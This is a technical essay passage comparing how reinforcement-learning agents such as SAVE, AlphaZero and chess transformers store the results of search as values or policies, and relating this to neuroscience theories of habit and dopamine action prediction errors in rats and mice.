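$\mathcal{L}_Q$ is an ordinary Q-learning loss, which moves $Q_\theta$ for the action taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. $\mathcal{L}_A$, the amortisation loss, compares the search's values with the network's action by action, after a softmax converts each set into probabilities.

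A softmax depends only on the differences between values, so 0.9 and 0.4 become probabilities of 62% and 38%, and so do −0.1 and −0.6. The amortisation loss alone would therefore teach the network which actions are better and by how much, but not whether any of them is good. AlphaZero's visit counts also omit this information. The Q-learning loss uses real rewards to teach the network how good the actions are. Hamrick and colleagues tried training the network to match the search's values exactly, but with ten simulations this did worse on one task than leaving out the amortisation loss. They suspect that values from so few simulations are too noisy to copy exactly.

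The amortisation loss corrects errors that Q-learning misses when the agent acts by search. If the network overrates an action, the search simulates it, finds the mistake and picks something else. The agent never takes the bad action in the world, so Q-learning gets no experience that would lower its value. Hamrick and colleagues saw this on tasks in which an agent stacks blocks to bridge obstacles or reach a target. Without the amortisation loss, performance dropped steeply when they turned search off at test time, a sign that the stored values were poor and search had been making up for them.

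### Walking the tightrope

Hamrick and colleagues suspected that learning from visit counts would fail when an agent has many bad options and little time to search. To test this, they built Tightrope, a toy environment with 11 states in a chain and 100 actions in each. A set percentage of the actions end the episode at once, and the rest lead to the next state. The fatal actions differ from state to state but stay the same between episodes, so an agent can learn to avoid them. In the dense version, each safe step earns 0.1. In the sparse version, the agent earns 1 only on reaching a final state. With 95% of the actions fatal, an agent acting at random would cross the full chain about once in ten trillion attempts, so the sparse version varies the position of the final state to make some episodes short.

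SAVE was compared with a learner modelled on AlphaZero, which trained a policy on visit counts and a state value on returns. In the first comparison, both agents stored what they learned in tables, so the limits of neural networks could not affect the results. After 500 episodes, SAVE had solved every setting with dense rewards and most of those with sparse rewards. The visit-count learner struggled when the search was short and most actions were fatal, especially with sparse rewards. With larger search budgets, both methods solved the task reliably. SAVE also did better in a second comparison, which used neural networks, sparse rewards, 95% fatal actions and ten simulations per decision. At small budgets, the visit-count learner did worse than even Q-learning without search.

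Hamrick and colleagues' explanation is that a short search may spend most of its simulations on bad actions, so the visit counts favor those actions. This is plausible, since ten actions picked at random from 100 miss all five safe ones 58% of the time. When that happens, the search gives each of the ten fatal actions a tenth of the visits. Training copies these shares into the policy, and apart from some added noise, the next search returns to the same ten. After trying the same actions, SAVE records a value of 0 for each, which gives them no advantage over the 90 it has not tried. Once any safe action acquires a positive value, the fatal ones rank below it.

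Tightrope demonstrates a mechanism under conditions chosen to bring it out, and all the agents had a perfect model. The results are weak evidence about AlphaZero's own training, which used 800 simulations per position, with a few dozen legal moves in each. SAVE also discards the information in visit counts about how thoroughly the search has checked each action's value. Hamrick and colleagues name storing that confidence alongside the value as a goal for later work.

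More data alone does not explain the gain from stored search values. With ten simulations per decision, a SAVE agent gets about ten times as many transitions as an agent that only acts, but on the block-stacking tasks, a Q-learning agent with ten times the experience still did worse than SAVE.

### From a value to a move

An agent that has stored $V(s)$ for every state still needs to know where each move leads before it can choose one. It can then compute $R(s')+\gamma V(s')$ for each resulting state and pick the move with the largest total. In chess, the rules determine the result of every move, so a program could play from the value head without any deeper search by generating the position after each legal move and running the network on all of them. A person in an unfamiliar building who knows how pleasant every room is, but not which door leads where, gets little help from that knowledge.

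An agent that stores action values can choose without a model, by taking the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$. It has to store more, since each state needs a value for every action. AlphaZero's encoding of chess has 4,672 possible moves, so an action-value head in that format would have 4,672 outputs instead of the value head's one. Stored action values also depend on what each action leads to. If a door now opens onto a different room, an agent with state values can fix its choice by correcting its model of that door, while an agent with action values has to relearn the value of going through it.

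### The six-state world again

With $\gamma=1$, the stored values in the six-state world are 10 for states 1 and 3 and 1 for states 2 and 4. The table shows what the learner has stored after each change, once it has started in states 3 and 4 often enough to relearn their values completely, as it does in the experiments.

| Change | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) | V(4) | Start chosen from V(1) and V(2) | Start chosen from V(3) and V(4) |
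|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward revaluation | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | State 1 | State 2 |
| Transition revaluation | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | State 1 | State 2 |
| Policy revaluation | 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 | State 1 | State 2 |

The first two columns never change because the learner has not returned to states 1 and 2. If it compares the two starts by looking one step ahead, it uses only these two values and gets all three cases wrong. With a model of where states 1 and 2 lead, it can look one step further, use the corrected values of states 3 and 4, and get all three right. A little search can therefore compensate for outdated values, provided it reaches states whose values are up to date.

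After policy revaluation, choices one step from the changed reward recover first. A learner at state 4 that knows state 7 now gives a reward of 20 will go there at once, because the reward arrives on the next step and the comparison uses no stored values. With action values and a learning rate of 0.1, a single visit to state 7 raises its stored value from 0 to 2, above the 1 for state 6. In both cases, the choice at the start remains wrong.

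That choice recovers only when the agent travels from the start again, and how long this takes depends on the change. After reward or transition revaluation, each trip through state 1 moves $V(1)$ a tenth of the way to 1, at a learning rate of 0.1. But $V(1)$ never falls below 1, the outdated value of state 2, so an agent that always takes the higher value never switches. It has to try state 2 at least once. A single trip raises $V(2)$ to 1.9, and the agent then prefers state 2 once it has made 22 trips through state 1.

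The agent takes longer to adjust to policy revaluation because state 1 still gives the reward of 10 it expects, so its usual route produces no prediction error. Raising $V(2)$ above 10 takes seven trips through state 2, or about 140 trips in total if the agent tries state 2 once in every 20.

Action values lag a little further. When the agent starts out towards state 2, Q-learning updates the value of that choice from the stored value of the next action, the step from state 2 to state 4, which is still out of date. The agent corrects that second value only when it takes the step, so the correction doesn't reach the starting choice until the following trip. An agent that learns from complete results, as AlphaZero does, still has to make the trip, but it avoids this delay because the result of one trip becomes a target for every state along the way.

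If its model is current, a search can update these values without the agent having to move. RootStrap would correct state 1 by searching from state 1, and TreeStrap would correct states 1 to 4 in a single search from the start. Training on stored experience works against these corrections. MuZero trains on its most recent million board games, or 125,000 sequences of Atari play, each stored with the rewards that applied when the agent played it. In the six-state world a ten-step target covers the whole route, so an old trip through state 1 would keep supplying a value of 10 until newer trips replaced it. Searching the old states again, as MuZero Reanalyze does, would refresh the policy targets but leave that recorded 10 in place. Hamrick and colleagues mention a similar risk for SAVE, whose saved search values become misleading as the network improves. They found no harm in practice, in environments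 whose rewards and rules stayed the same throughout training.

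## How much of a search each kind of storage keeps

In the six-state world, a table can store the result of a search exactly, so the stored result becomes wrong only after something changes. Chess has far too many positions for a table, so a network has to generalise from the positions it trained on, and it reproduces the search imperfectly even when the rules and aim of the game stay the same. Researchers measure how much is lost by comparing the network playing without search to the program that searches.

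### Three targets from one chess engine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested which result of a search is best to store. Their teacher was Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, which searches deeply and evaluates positions with a small, fast network. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning from each position, and another 50 milliseconds for each legal move. The dataset, ChessBench, contains 530 million position values and 15.3 billion move values. Computing them one after another would take about 8,900 days.

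"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes transformers, the type of network that language models use, trained on one of three targets. A state-value network predicts the chance of winning from a position. The player looks one move ahead and picks the move that leads to the worst position for the opponent. An action-value network predicts the chance of winning after a given move in a given position, and the player picks the move with the highest prediction. A best-move network predicts which move the chess engine Stockfish rated highest, which is called behavioral cloning.

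The table compares small networks of 9 million parameters trained on the same million games. A player solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution. The rank correlation compares the player's ordering of all legal moves with Stockfish's, and runs from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. The last two columns give Elo ratings from tournaments between the three players, with the best-move player set to 0. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 to 91%.

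| Stored target | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's move chosen | Rank correlation | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 | 492 | 252 |
| State values | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 | 257 | 264 |
| Best moves | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 | 0 | 0 |

All three players reproduce Stockfish's first choice much better than they reproduce the rest of its ranking. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.259 means the player orders about 63% of move pairs the same way as Stockfish, compared with 50% for guessing.

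Action values lead in the first four columns, but they were trained on far more data. A position has about 30 legal moves, so a million games supply 1.6 billion action values and only 55 million state values or best moves. When Ruoss and colleagues retrained each network on 40 million examples, the lead of action values over state values disappeared except in rank correlation, and the two players' ratings differed by less than the margin of error.

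The best-move player stayed about 250 points behind, giving it an expected score of about 19% against either of the others. Its training labels also took the longest to produce, because Stockfish has to evaluate all 30 or so moves to identify the best one, which takes 1.5 seconds. The label then records only that move. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that this discarded information explains most of the gap, and they expect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would largely close it, but they did not test this. AlphaZero's policy head does learn from a distribution, so the weak result for best moves is little evidence about policies trained that way.

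The best-move player runs its network once to choose a move, while the other two run theirs once for every legal move. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes such value-based players as searches of depth one. Its transformers, trained on the same three targets, reached much lower ratings and ranked in a different order. In one set of results, the best-move player was rated 1467 and the state-value player 1078. A tree search with 100 simulations reached only 1469, presumably because a search gains little from poor values. Which target works best therefore depends partly on how well the network has learned it.

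### Playing from one head

Ruoss and colleagues also entered AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, in a tournament with their own networks. Each program played in three versions. The policy-only player makes the move that the policy head rates highest. The value-only player chooses its move with the value head, as the state-value player does. The third version runs a search of 400 simulations, half the number AlphaZero used in training.

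| Program | Measure | Policy head only | Value head only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Elo | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero | Puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Elo | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

By these ratings, AlphaZero with search would score about 98% against its own policy head and 94% against its value head. For Leela, the figures are 96% and 93%. Both heads store enough to play well, but search adds a lot to each.

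The value-only player is stronger in both programs, by 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. The tournament does not show how much of this lead comes from better storage and how much from looking one move ahead, which only the value-only player does. It evaluates the board after each move, so it can notice that a move loses a piece, while the policy-only player has to judge all the moves from the current position.

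Looking one move ahead also takes time. AlphaZero's policy-only player took 4.5 milliseconds per move, its value-only player 127 and the full search 293. Leela's value-only player took as long as its 400-simulation search, about 117 milliseconds, because Ruoss and colleagues evaluated the legal moves one at a time.

The ChessBench researchers warn that comparisons between different engines come with "a lot of caveats". AlphaZero and Leela use the history of the game, whereas the ChessBench transformers receive little beyond the current position. AlphaZero learned from 44 million games of self-play, and the largest transformer from 10 million human games that Stockfish had annotated. The researchers draw firm conclusions only within their own family of networks. Comparing one program with and without search avoids most of these problems, since the network is the same.

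The largest ChessBench transformer, with 270 million parameters, had a tournament rating of 2299. Its teacher, Stockfish searching each legal move for 50 milliseconds, had a rating of 2711. Stockfish was stronger, at 2935, when it could divide about the same total time, 1.5 seconds, freely among the moves. The transformer approximated its teacher well but remained about 400 points behind it, and Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a larger network would close the gap.

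Stored chess knowledge also depends on familiar positions. Fischer random chess shuffles the starting order of the pieces on the back rank but keeps almost all the other rules. The 9-million-parameter network's Lichess rating was 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in this variant. The 515-point drop is only a rough measure, because the people who play the variant may differ from those who play ordinary chess.

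### A won game without a plan

A search that finds a forced checkmate also finds the moves that lead to it, but a stored value records only that the position is winning. In ChessBench, for example, Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took.

In one game against a person with a Lichess rating of 2145, their smallest network could force mate in three moves by checking with a knight on h6. A knight check on d6 also won, but took five moves. Both moves had the highest possible value, and the network played the slower one. On its next turn it had no record of the line it had started, so it could keep switching between winning lines. Each extra move is another chance to make a mistake, and the network sometimes drew or even lost games that it had practically won.

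Ruoss and colleagues fixed this with a little search. If the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, Stockfish chose among them. The transformers' results against people and bots therefore include some help from Stockfish in won positions.

Training on discounted values would remove the tie. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, mate in three is worth 0.970 and mate in five 0.951, a difference of more than two of the 128 bins into which the larger networks sort values. The player could then reach checkmate without a stored plan by choosing the highest value on every turn, but only if the values were accurate at every position along the way. A player that has already found the line by search only has to follow it.

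Storing best moves does not avoid the problem in ChessBench. When several moves had the same value, the researchers arbitrarily chose one as the label, so the best-move network learned to imitate an arbitrary winning move.

A policy that learns from visit counts keeps short combinations better than long ones. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested one of Leela's transformers on positions with a forced mate, always playing its top-rated move. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. A longer mate gives the network more chances to make a mistake, but the first move is also harder to find. If a mate in five turns into a typical mate in four after the first move, the network finds that first move only about 75% of the time.

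In 71% of the puzzles that the network failed, it ranked the correct move second. Its move probabilities therefore retained more of the search than its top move alone, and a search that started from them would probably try the correct move early.

### When the two heads disagree

AlphaZero's loss trains the policy head and the value head on different targets, and no term requires the two to be consistent. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found that the two heads can contradict each other about the same position. They studied tic-tac-toe, tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board and Connect Four, which are all solved games, so they could check the value head against the true result.

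In tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero quickly learned to play perfectly, but its value head was wrong about many positions, mainly those it had rarely or never visited in training. In some of them, the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. Grupen and colleagues point out that search hides these errors, because the complete program can still play perfectly.

To measure the disagreement, the researchers used a softmax to turn the values of the positions after each legal move into move probabilities, then calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between these and the probabilities from the search. The two larger games have too many positions to check them all, so the researchers made AlphaZero play its lowest-rated moves against itself, which led to positions that training had neglected. They collected 10,241 endgame positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect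 Four where the value head made a large error. The average divergence in these positions was 1.41 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 0.975 in Connect Four. Because the positions were selected for their errors, they show that the heads can disagree badly but not how often they do in normal play.

Their remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. During self-play, the program sometimes chooses its move from the value-based probabilities instead of the search. VISA-VIS also adds a rotated, reflected or color-swapped copy of each position to the training data, picking the one whose predicted value differs most from the original's. The disagreement fell by 50% in tic-tac-toe, 76% in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 56.5% in Connect Four. The average value error in the selected positions fell by 55% in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 45% in Connect Four. Training took no longer.

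The size of the disagreement is hard to interpret because the measure does not reach zero even when both heads are right. In a Connect Four position with one winning move and six losing ones, the exact values are 1 and −1. The softmax of these values gives the winning move a probability of only 55%, so the divergence from a policy that is certain of this move is about 0.59. This may explain why a version of AlphaZero trained from random tic-tac-toe positions had a higher measured disagreement than the standard version, even though it had almost no large value errors. Positions where one head chooses a winning move and the other predicts a loss are clearer evidence of a real disagreement.

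Both heads learned from games with the same definition of winning, so any conflict between them came from different estimates of the facts, not different goals. Where their outputs conflict, the move chosen without search depends on which head the player uses.

### The gap to search in 2025 and 2026

Networks that play without search have improved since ChessBench. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 191 million parameters on games that Leela had played against itself with search. They set their rating scale by giving the largest ChessBench network its published rating of 2299. On this scale, their policy-only player reached 2374 and their value-only player 2466, each with a margin of error of just under 40 points. The policy-only player needed about one fifty-sixth as much computation per move as the ChessBench network. It was 92 points behind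 the value-only player, a smaller gap than those of AlphaZero and Leela in the ChessBench tournament. However, an older Leela network in the same study had a gap of only 72 points.

Better networks also improve the search that uses them, so this progress does not necessarily narrow the gap between playing with and without search. The same transformer raised the strength of the full Leela engine by more than 100 points over an earlier network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured the gap in a system built with limited computing power. Its final network had a rating of 1,658 with the policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, though the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller network distilled from the final one reached 2,697 with 10,000 searches, over 1,000 points above the larger network without search.

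Training a network specifically to play without search has recovered little of this. Miłosz and colleagues started from a Leela policy rated 2374 and trained it further by self-play without search, rewarding it for game results. After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8. When they instead trained the same network only on puzzles, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. This is a reason to give more weight to ChessBench's tournament results than to its puzzle scores.

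Ratings from different studies aren't directly comparable. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an unchanged program's rating can vary significantly with the other programs in the tournament. The largest ChessBench network had a Lichess rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against bots. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the three main ChessBench networks between 2403 and 2584 in games against Stockfish, with the middle-sized network ahead of the largest. A player that used Stockfish's search to a depth of 12 was rated 3009 on the same scale, with a wide margin of error. A network with search was well ahead of the same network without it in the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran and in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*. In one set of results in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, however, search was barely ahead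 of the best-move player. The lead depends on the length of the search, and probably also on the quality of the network that guides it.

The recent evidence for Go is less direct. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested a tree search with automatically discovered evaluation rules against KataGo, a strong Go program, on a 9×9 board. KataGo played from its network alone, without searching. The tree search won 1.2% of games with 100 simulations per move and 9.6% with 1,600. A well-trained network can therefore beat a long search that relies on poor evaluations, but these games do not measure how much KataGo loses by not searching.

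## Habits in animals: stored actions or stored values

Neuroscientists infer what a rat's brain has stored from how the rat behaves after something changes, because they can't switch off its search and test what remains, as programmers can with each head of a chess program's network. They have concentrated on habits, the responses that persist after an animal stops wanting the outcome. One theory is that the brain stores how much reward each action should eventually bring, much as SAVE's network does. A rival theory is that it stores only a tendency to repeat what the animal usually does in a situation, which is closer to AlphaZero's policy head.

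### Habits as stored values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that animals have two controllers. One searches a tree of possible actions and outcomes, which they link to the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. The other acts from cached values, which they place in the dorsolateral striatum. This region is part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions.

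Their main example is a rat that presses a lever to release a pellet and then enters a food magazine to eat it. The tree-search controller stores which state follows each action and what the pellet is worth. The caching controller stores one number for each action in each state and learns it by temporal-difference learning. In its simplest form, the update rule is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

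The term in brackets is a reward prediction error. Daw and colleagues used a version that also tracks how uncertain each value is. If the pellet is worth 1 and $\gamma$ is 1, pressing the lever and the magazine entry that follows both end up with a value of 1.

If the experimenter then pairs the pellets with illness, the cached value of the press stays at 1, because that number contains no information about pellets. The value falls only after the rat has eaten another pellet and then pressed the lever again.

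The theory is appealing partly because it fits a well-known finding about dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to each other. Many dopamine neurons respond to an unexpected reward, and with learning their response moves to the stimulus that predicts the reward. A reward prediction error behaves the same way.

In the book chapter *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (2005), the same three researchers describe caching as storing the anticipated results of a search. Their version stores a value for each state and an "advantage" for each action, which is how much better the action is than the state's usual value. If a state is worth 0.8 and pressing the lever has an advantage of 0.2, the press is worth 1, as a tree search would have calculated. The critic holds the state values, and the actor uses them to learn a policy.

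The actor in this theory is therefore also a stored policy, but it learns from reward prediction errors rather than from search. Both controllers learn from the same experience, and Daw and colleagues kept them strictly separate in most of their analysis. The cache in their model is therefore not a distilled search, even though it stores the same kind of number that a distilled search would.

Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain chooses between the two controllers by using the one with the less uncertain estimate of the action's value. Early in training this is tree search, because it applies each new experience to every state at once, while information passes back slowly through cached values. With more training the cached values become less uncertain. Training does not remove the errors in search, though, because the brain has to take shortcuts at each step of a long search and the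 resulting errors accumulate. The lever press is one step further from the food than the magazine entry, so in their simulation cached values come to control the lever press while search still controls the magazine entry.

The model fits several findings in rats. Rats press a lever less for devalued food after moderate training but not after extensive training. Even extensively trained rats stay sensitive to devaluation if they have learned two actions for two different foods. In the model, this happens because their experience is spread over more states and actions, which leaves the cache less certain. Entries into the food magazine also stay sensitive, although Daw and colleagues consider this evidence less persuasive.

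Lesions support the division into two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train, and rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, are insensitive even after moderate training. But we cannot tell from these lesions what the habit system stores, because destroying it would have the same effect whether it stored values or action tendencies.

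### Habits as repeated actions

In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) returned to an older idea that a stimulus triggers a habit directly, without the animal evaluating the outcome. In a chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues find this idea in the work of early psychologists such as William James and in recent research on human habits. On this view, repeating an action builds a habit whether or not a reward follows.

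In their model, each state has a habit strength $H$ for every action, and the learner updates the strengths after each choice:

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha_H\left[A(a)-H(s,a)\right]$$

$A(a)$ is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others, and $\alpha_H$ is the learning rate. The rule does not include reward. At a learning rate of 0.01, an action that starts at zero reaches a strength of 0.5 after 69 repetitions and 0.9 after 230. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, which uses the same equation, notes that people's ratings of their own habits also rise quickly at first and then level off.

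AlphaZero trains its policy head with a rule of similar form. A training step changes the score of each move in proportion to $\pi(a)-p(a)$, the search's probability minus the network's. Replacing the search probabilities with 1 for the move played and 0 for the others would turn this correction into the bracket in the habit rule. The two targets would have the same average, because AlphaZero picks its training moves at random with the probabilities $\pi$. But AlphaZero copies the output of a search, while an animal with this rule copies whatever it does, including its mistakes.

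### Predictions that can separate the theories

Both theories predict that a habit survives devaluation, because a large meal changes neither a rat's cached values nor its habit strengths. Withholding food during the test also removes the experience that would distinguish the theories.

Suppose the rat kept earning the food it no longer wants, and the food is now worth 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, seven presses would reduce a stored value from 1 to 0.48 but raise a habit strength from 0.9 to 0.95. In a real rat, the goal-directed system would probably prevent many of these presses, so the difference would be harder to see.

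| Situation | Habit stored as a value | Habit stored as an action tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Devalued food, tested without food | Persists | Persists |
| The animal keeps earning the devalued food | Weakens with each outcome | Strengthens with each repetition |
| A larger reward for the same number of repetitions | Stronger | Equally strong |
| Many repetitions for little reward | Weak | Strong |
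| Signal that drives learning | Difference between actual and predicted reward | Difference between actual and predicted action |

Models with one process and models with two can both reproduce the devaluation result, so reproducing it is a weak test of a model. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) simulates it with two interacting processes. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026) uses a single process to simulate devaluation after 1 to 40 training sessions.

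A rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food is devalued may not have formed a habit if it has not yet eaten the food again in its devalued state. The chapter by Daw and colleagues describes experiments in which rats reduced their magazine entries immediately after devaluation but reduced their lever presses only if they had eaten the devalued food. An extensively trained habit usually persists even after that experience.

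The evidence from people tends to support the repetition account, but only indirectly. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* combined a task with several stages of choice and a devaluation test. In two experiments, people who learned more from a model of the task were later more sensitive to devaluation. The stored-value theory would lead us to expect a separate link between habits and a sign of learning from cached values, but none was found. A noisy measure could also explain its absence.

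*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) found that people tended to repeat actions regardless of past rewards, and that repetition reduced the influence of goal-directed control. The researchers suggest that this bias could contribute to habits. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) makes the stronger claim that cached-value learning has little in common with habits, because it depends entirely on outcomes.

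*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have struggled to reproduce in people the shift to habit that long training produces in animals. The study examined another standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward. In principle, this test could help to separate the theories, because a stored value would fall as the rewards stopped, while an action tendency would adapt more slowly. However, the test did not detect habit formation.

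### DopAct: a habit system that copies a goal-directed one

Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, built repetition learning into a model of the basal ganglia called DopAct, which has three systems. The valuation system estimates how much reward the animal should try to get in its present situation, which depends partly on its bodily reserves. The goal-directed system learns how reward depends on the action taken in each state. The habit system learns which action the animal generally takes in each state.

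The model chooses the action that is most probable given the desired reward $R$ and the state $s$. Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining prior expectations with new evidence, gives

$$P(a\mid R,s)\propto P(R\mid a,s)\,P(a\mid s)$$

The goal-directed system supplies the first factor, which is how likely the desired reward is after each action. The habit system supplies the second, which is how likely the animal is to take that action in a given state, regardless of the reward. Each system has more influence when its estimates are more certain.

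Bogacz illustrates this with the choice of how vigorously to act, such as how often to press a lever. Suppose that the animal wants a reward of 2, an intensity of 2 typically earns it, and the habit system suggests an intensity of 1. If both systems are equally certain, and their uncertainty has the usual bell shape, the most probable intensity is 1.5. The habit system then learns from an action prediction error:

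$$\delta_h=a_{\text{chosen}}-a_{\text{habit}}$$

In this case the error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the habit rises to 1.05, the next chosen intensity is 1.525, and so on until the habit reaches 2. At that point it matches the action of the goal-directed system, so the error is zero. Bogacz writes that the habit system learns to "mimic the choices made by the goal-directed system".

If the animal then eats its fill, the desired reward drops to 0, and so does the pressing intensity set by the goal-directed system. The habitual intensity is still 2. If the two systems are equally certain, the animal presses at an intensity of 1, and if the habit's variance is a quarter as large as the goal-directed system's, it presses at 1.6. The habit stores an intensity that suited the earlier reward, but no information about the reward itself. It weakens only because the goal-directed system keeps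 pulling the chosen intensity below the habitual one.

Among models of habit in the brain, DopAct is the closest to the distillation of search into a policy. Its habit system helps to determine the action and then learns from it, much as AlphaZero's policy head guides the search and then learns from the result. Both can fail to correct their own mistakes for the same kind of reason. In DopAct, if the goal-directed system were so uncertain that the habit alone decided, the chosen action would match the habitual one, and there would be no error to correct the habit even if it were wrong.

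The goal-directed system in DopAct, however, infers an action for the present state without searching through simulated future steps. Any reward expected further in the future enters as a value from the valuation system, which in most of Bogacz's simulations learns like an ordinary critic. The habit system thus copies a choice that takes the animal's current needs into account but does not come from planning a sequence of moves.

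Bogacz also assigned the errors to different dopamine neurons. In the model, dopamine signals errors about reward in the valuation and goal-directed systems. In the habit system, it signals how far the chosen action departs from the habitual one, so Bogacz predicted that it would respond strongly to unusual actions regardless of reward.

### An action prediction error in mice

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction in mice. A mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a central port. It heard half a second of overlapping tones, mostly low (5 to 10 kHz) or mostly high (20 to 40 kHz), and then had to go to the left or right port. The sound determined which port gave water.

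The researchers focused on the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Trained mice performed worse when a drug silenced this region, but not when the dorsomedial striatum was silenced. Eleven mice whose striatal tail was destroyed before training learned more slowly than ten control mice and reached a lower level of performance. Destroying only the dopamine neurons that supply the tail had a similar effect in nine mice, compared with five controls.

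Dopamine was measured with a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it. In the ventral striatum, at the front of the striatum, dopamine responded to reward. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when a mouse turned away from the recorded side of the brain, both in the task and while exploring an open arena. Leaving out the sound on some trials did not significantly change the response in the tail.

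The tail signal shrank between the first and last training sessions in the nine mice compared, and changes in their speed and turning angle did not account for the decline. An action prediction error should shrink as the mice learn, because the sound predicts their choices better and better, whereas a signal that merely accompanied movement would stay the same.

| Change | Dopamine in the tail of the striatum | Dopamine in the ventral striatum |
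|---|---|---|
| Mice learn the task | Falls (9 mice) | Response to the sound grows (7 mice) |
| Same choice after the same sound as before | Smaller | Larger |
| White noise replaces a familiar sound | Larger (6 mice) | Smaller (7 mice) |
| Reward larger than expected, or missing | No significant change | Changes as a reward prediction error would |

The white-noise test is especially informative because the movement was familiar and only the sound was new. The dopamine signal in the tail grew, as expected if the new sound did not yet predict the turn. The noise alone did not raise dopamine there when mice heard it in an open arena.

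To test the effect of reward size, the researchers gave three times the usual amount of water on a random tenth of trials and none on another tenth. In a separate test, one port gave three times as much water as the other, starting 100 trials into the session. Neither the unexpected amounts nor the higher predicted value significantly changed the tail signal.

The selection of mice weakens this result somewhat. The researchers excluded eight mice whose recordings, intended for the tail, showed responses to reward. They examined the brains of six and found the optical fiber outside the tail in each, which supports the exclusion. Still, part of the evidence that dopamine in the tail doesn't respond to reward comes from mice that the researchers had screened for reward responses. Dopamine there also responds to threats, such as an expanding dark shape overhead, so it is not a pure action signal.

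### Writing a habit with light

To test whether the shrinking signal drives learning or is only a by-product of it, Greenstreet and colleagues used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. After 150 normal trials, they triggered dopamine release on one side of the tail of the striatum as the mouse poked its nose into the central port, but only on trials in which the correct response to the sound was a turn away from that side.

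Over the session, the mice became biased towards the choice paired with the light. The bias appeared at both the lower light power (ten mice, 15 hemispheres) and the higher power (seven mice, 13 hemispheres). It built up gradually and did not appear on individual stimulated trials, so the dopamine did not simply push the mice to turn. Releasing dopamine in the ventral striatum at the same moment had no significant effect.

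Stimulating the tail of the striatum when the mouse reached a side port had no effect on later choices. When mice could choose freely between ports, stimulating the ventral striatum drew them to the port paired with stimulation, but stimulating the tail did not. The mice also showed no preference for or aversion to places where they received tail stimulation. The extra dopamine therefore strengthened the link between a sound and a turn without making the ports or places more attractive.

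Natural variation in the signal supported the same conclusion, though in fewer animals. Four mice were more likely to repeat their choice after a trial with a larger tail response. In six mice, a larger response also predicted that the next movement would follow a path more similar to the last one.

### Why repetition needs a teacher

An action prediction error cannot teach a mouse which port is correct. Suppose that a mouse goes left on a fraction $q$ of the low-tone trials. Under the repetition rule, the average change in the strength of going left is

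$$\alpha_H\left[q(1-H)+(1-q)(0-H)\right]=\alpha_H(q-H)$$

The strength $H$ stops changing when it equals $q$. A mouse that chooses at random goes left half the time, so its strength settles at 0.5, whichever side has the water. If something else raises $q$ to 0.8, the strength also rises to 0.8 and starts to support the correct choice.

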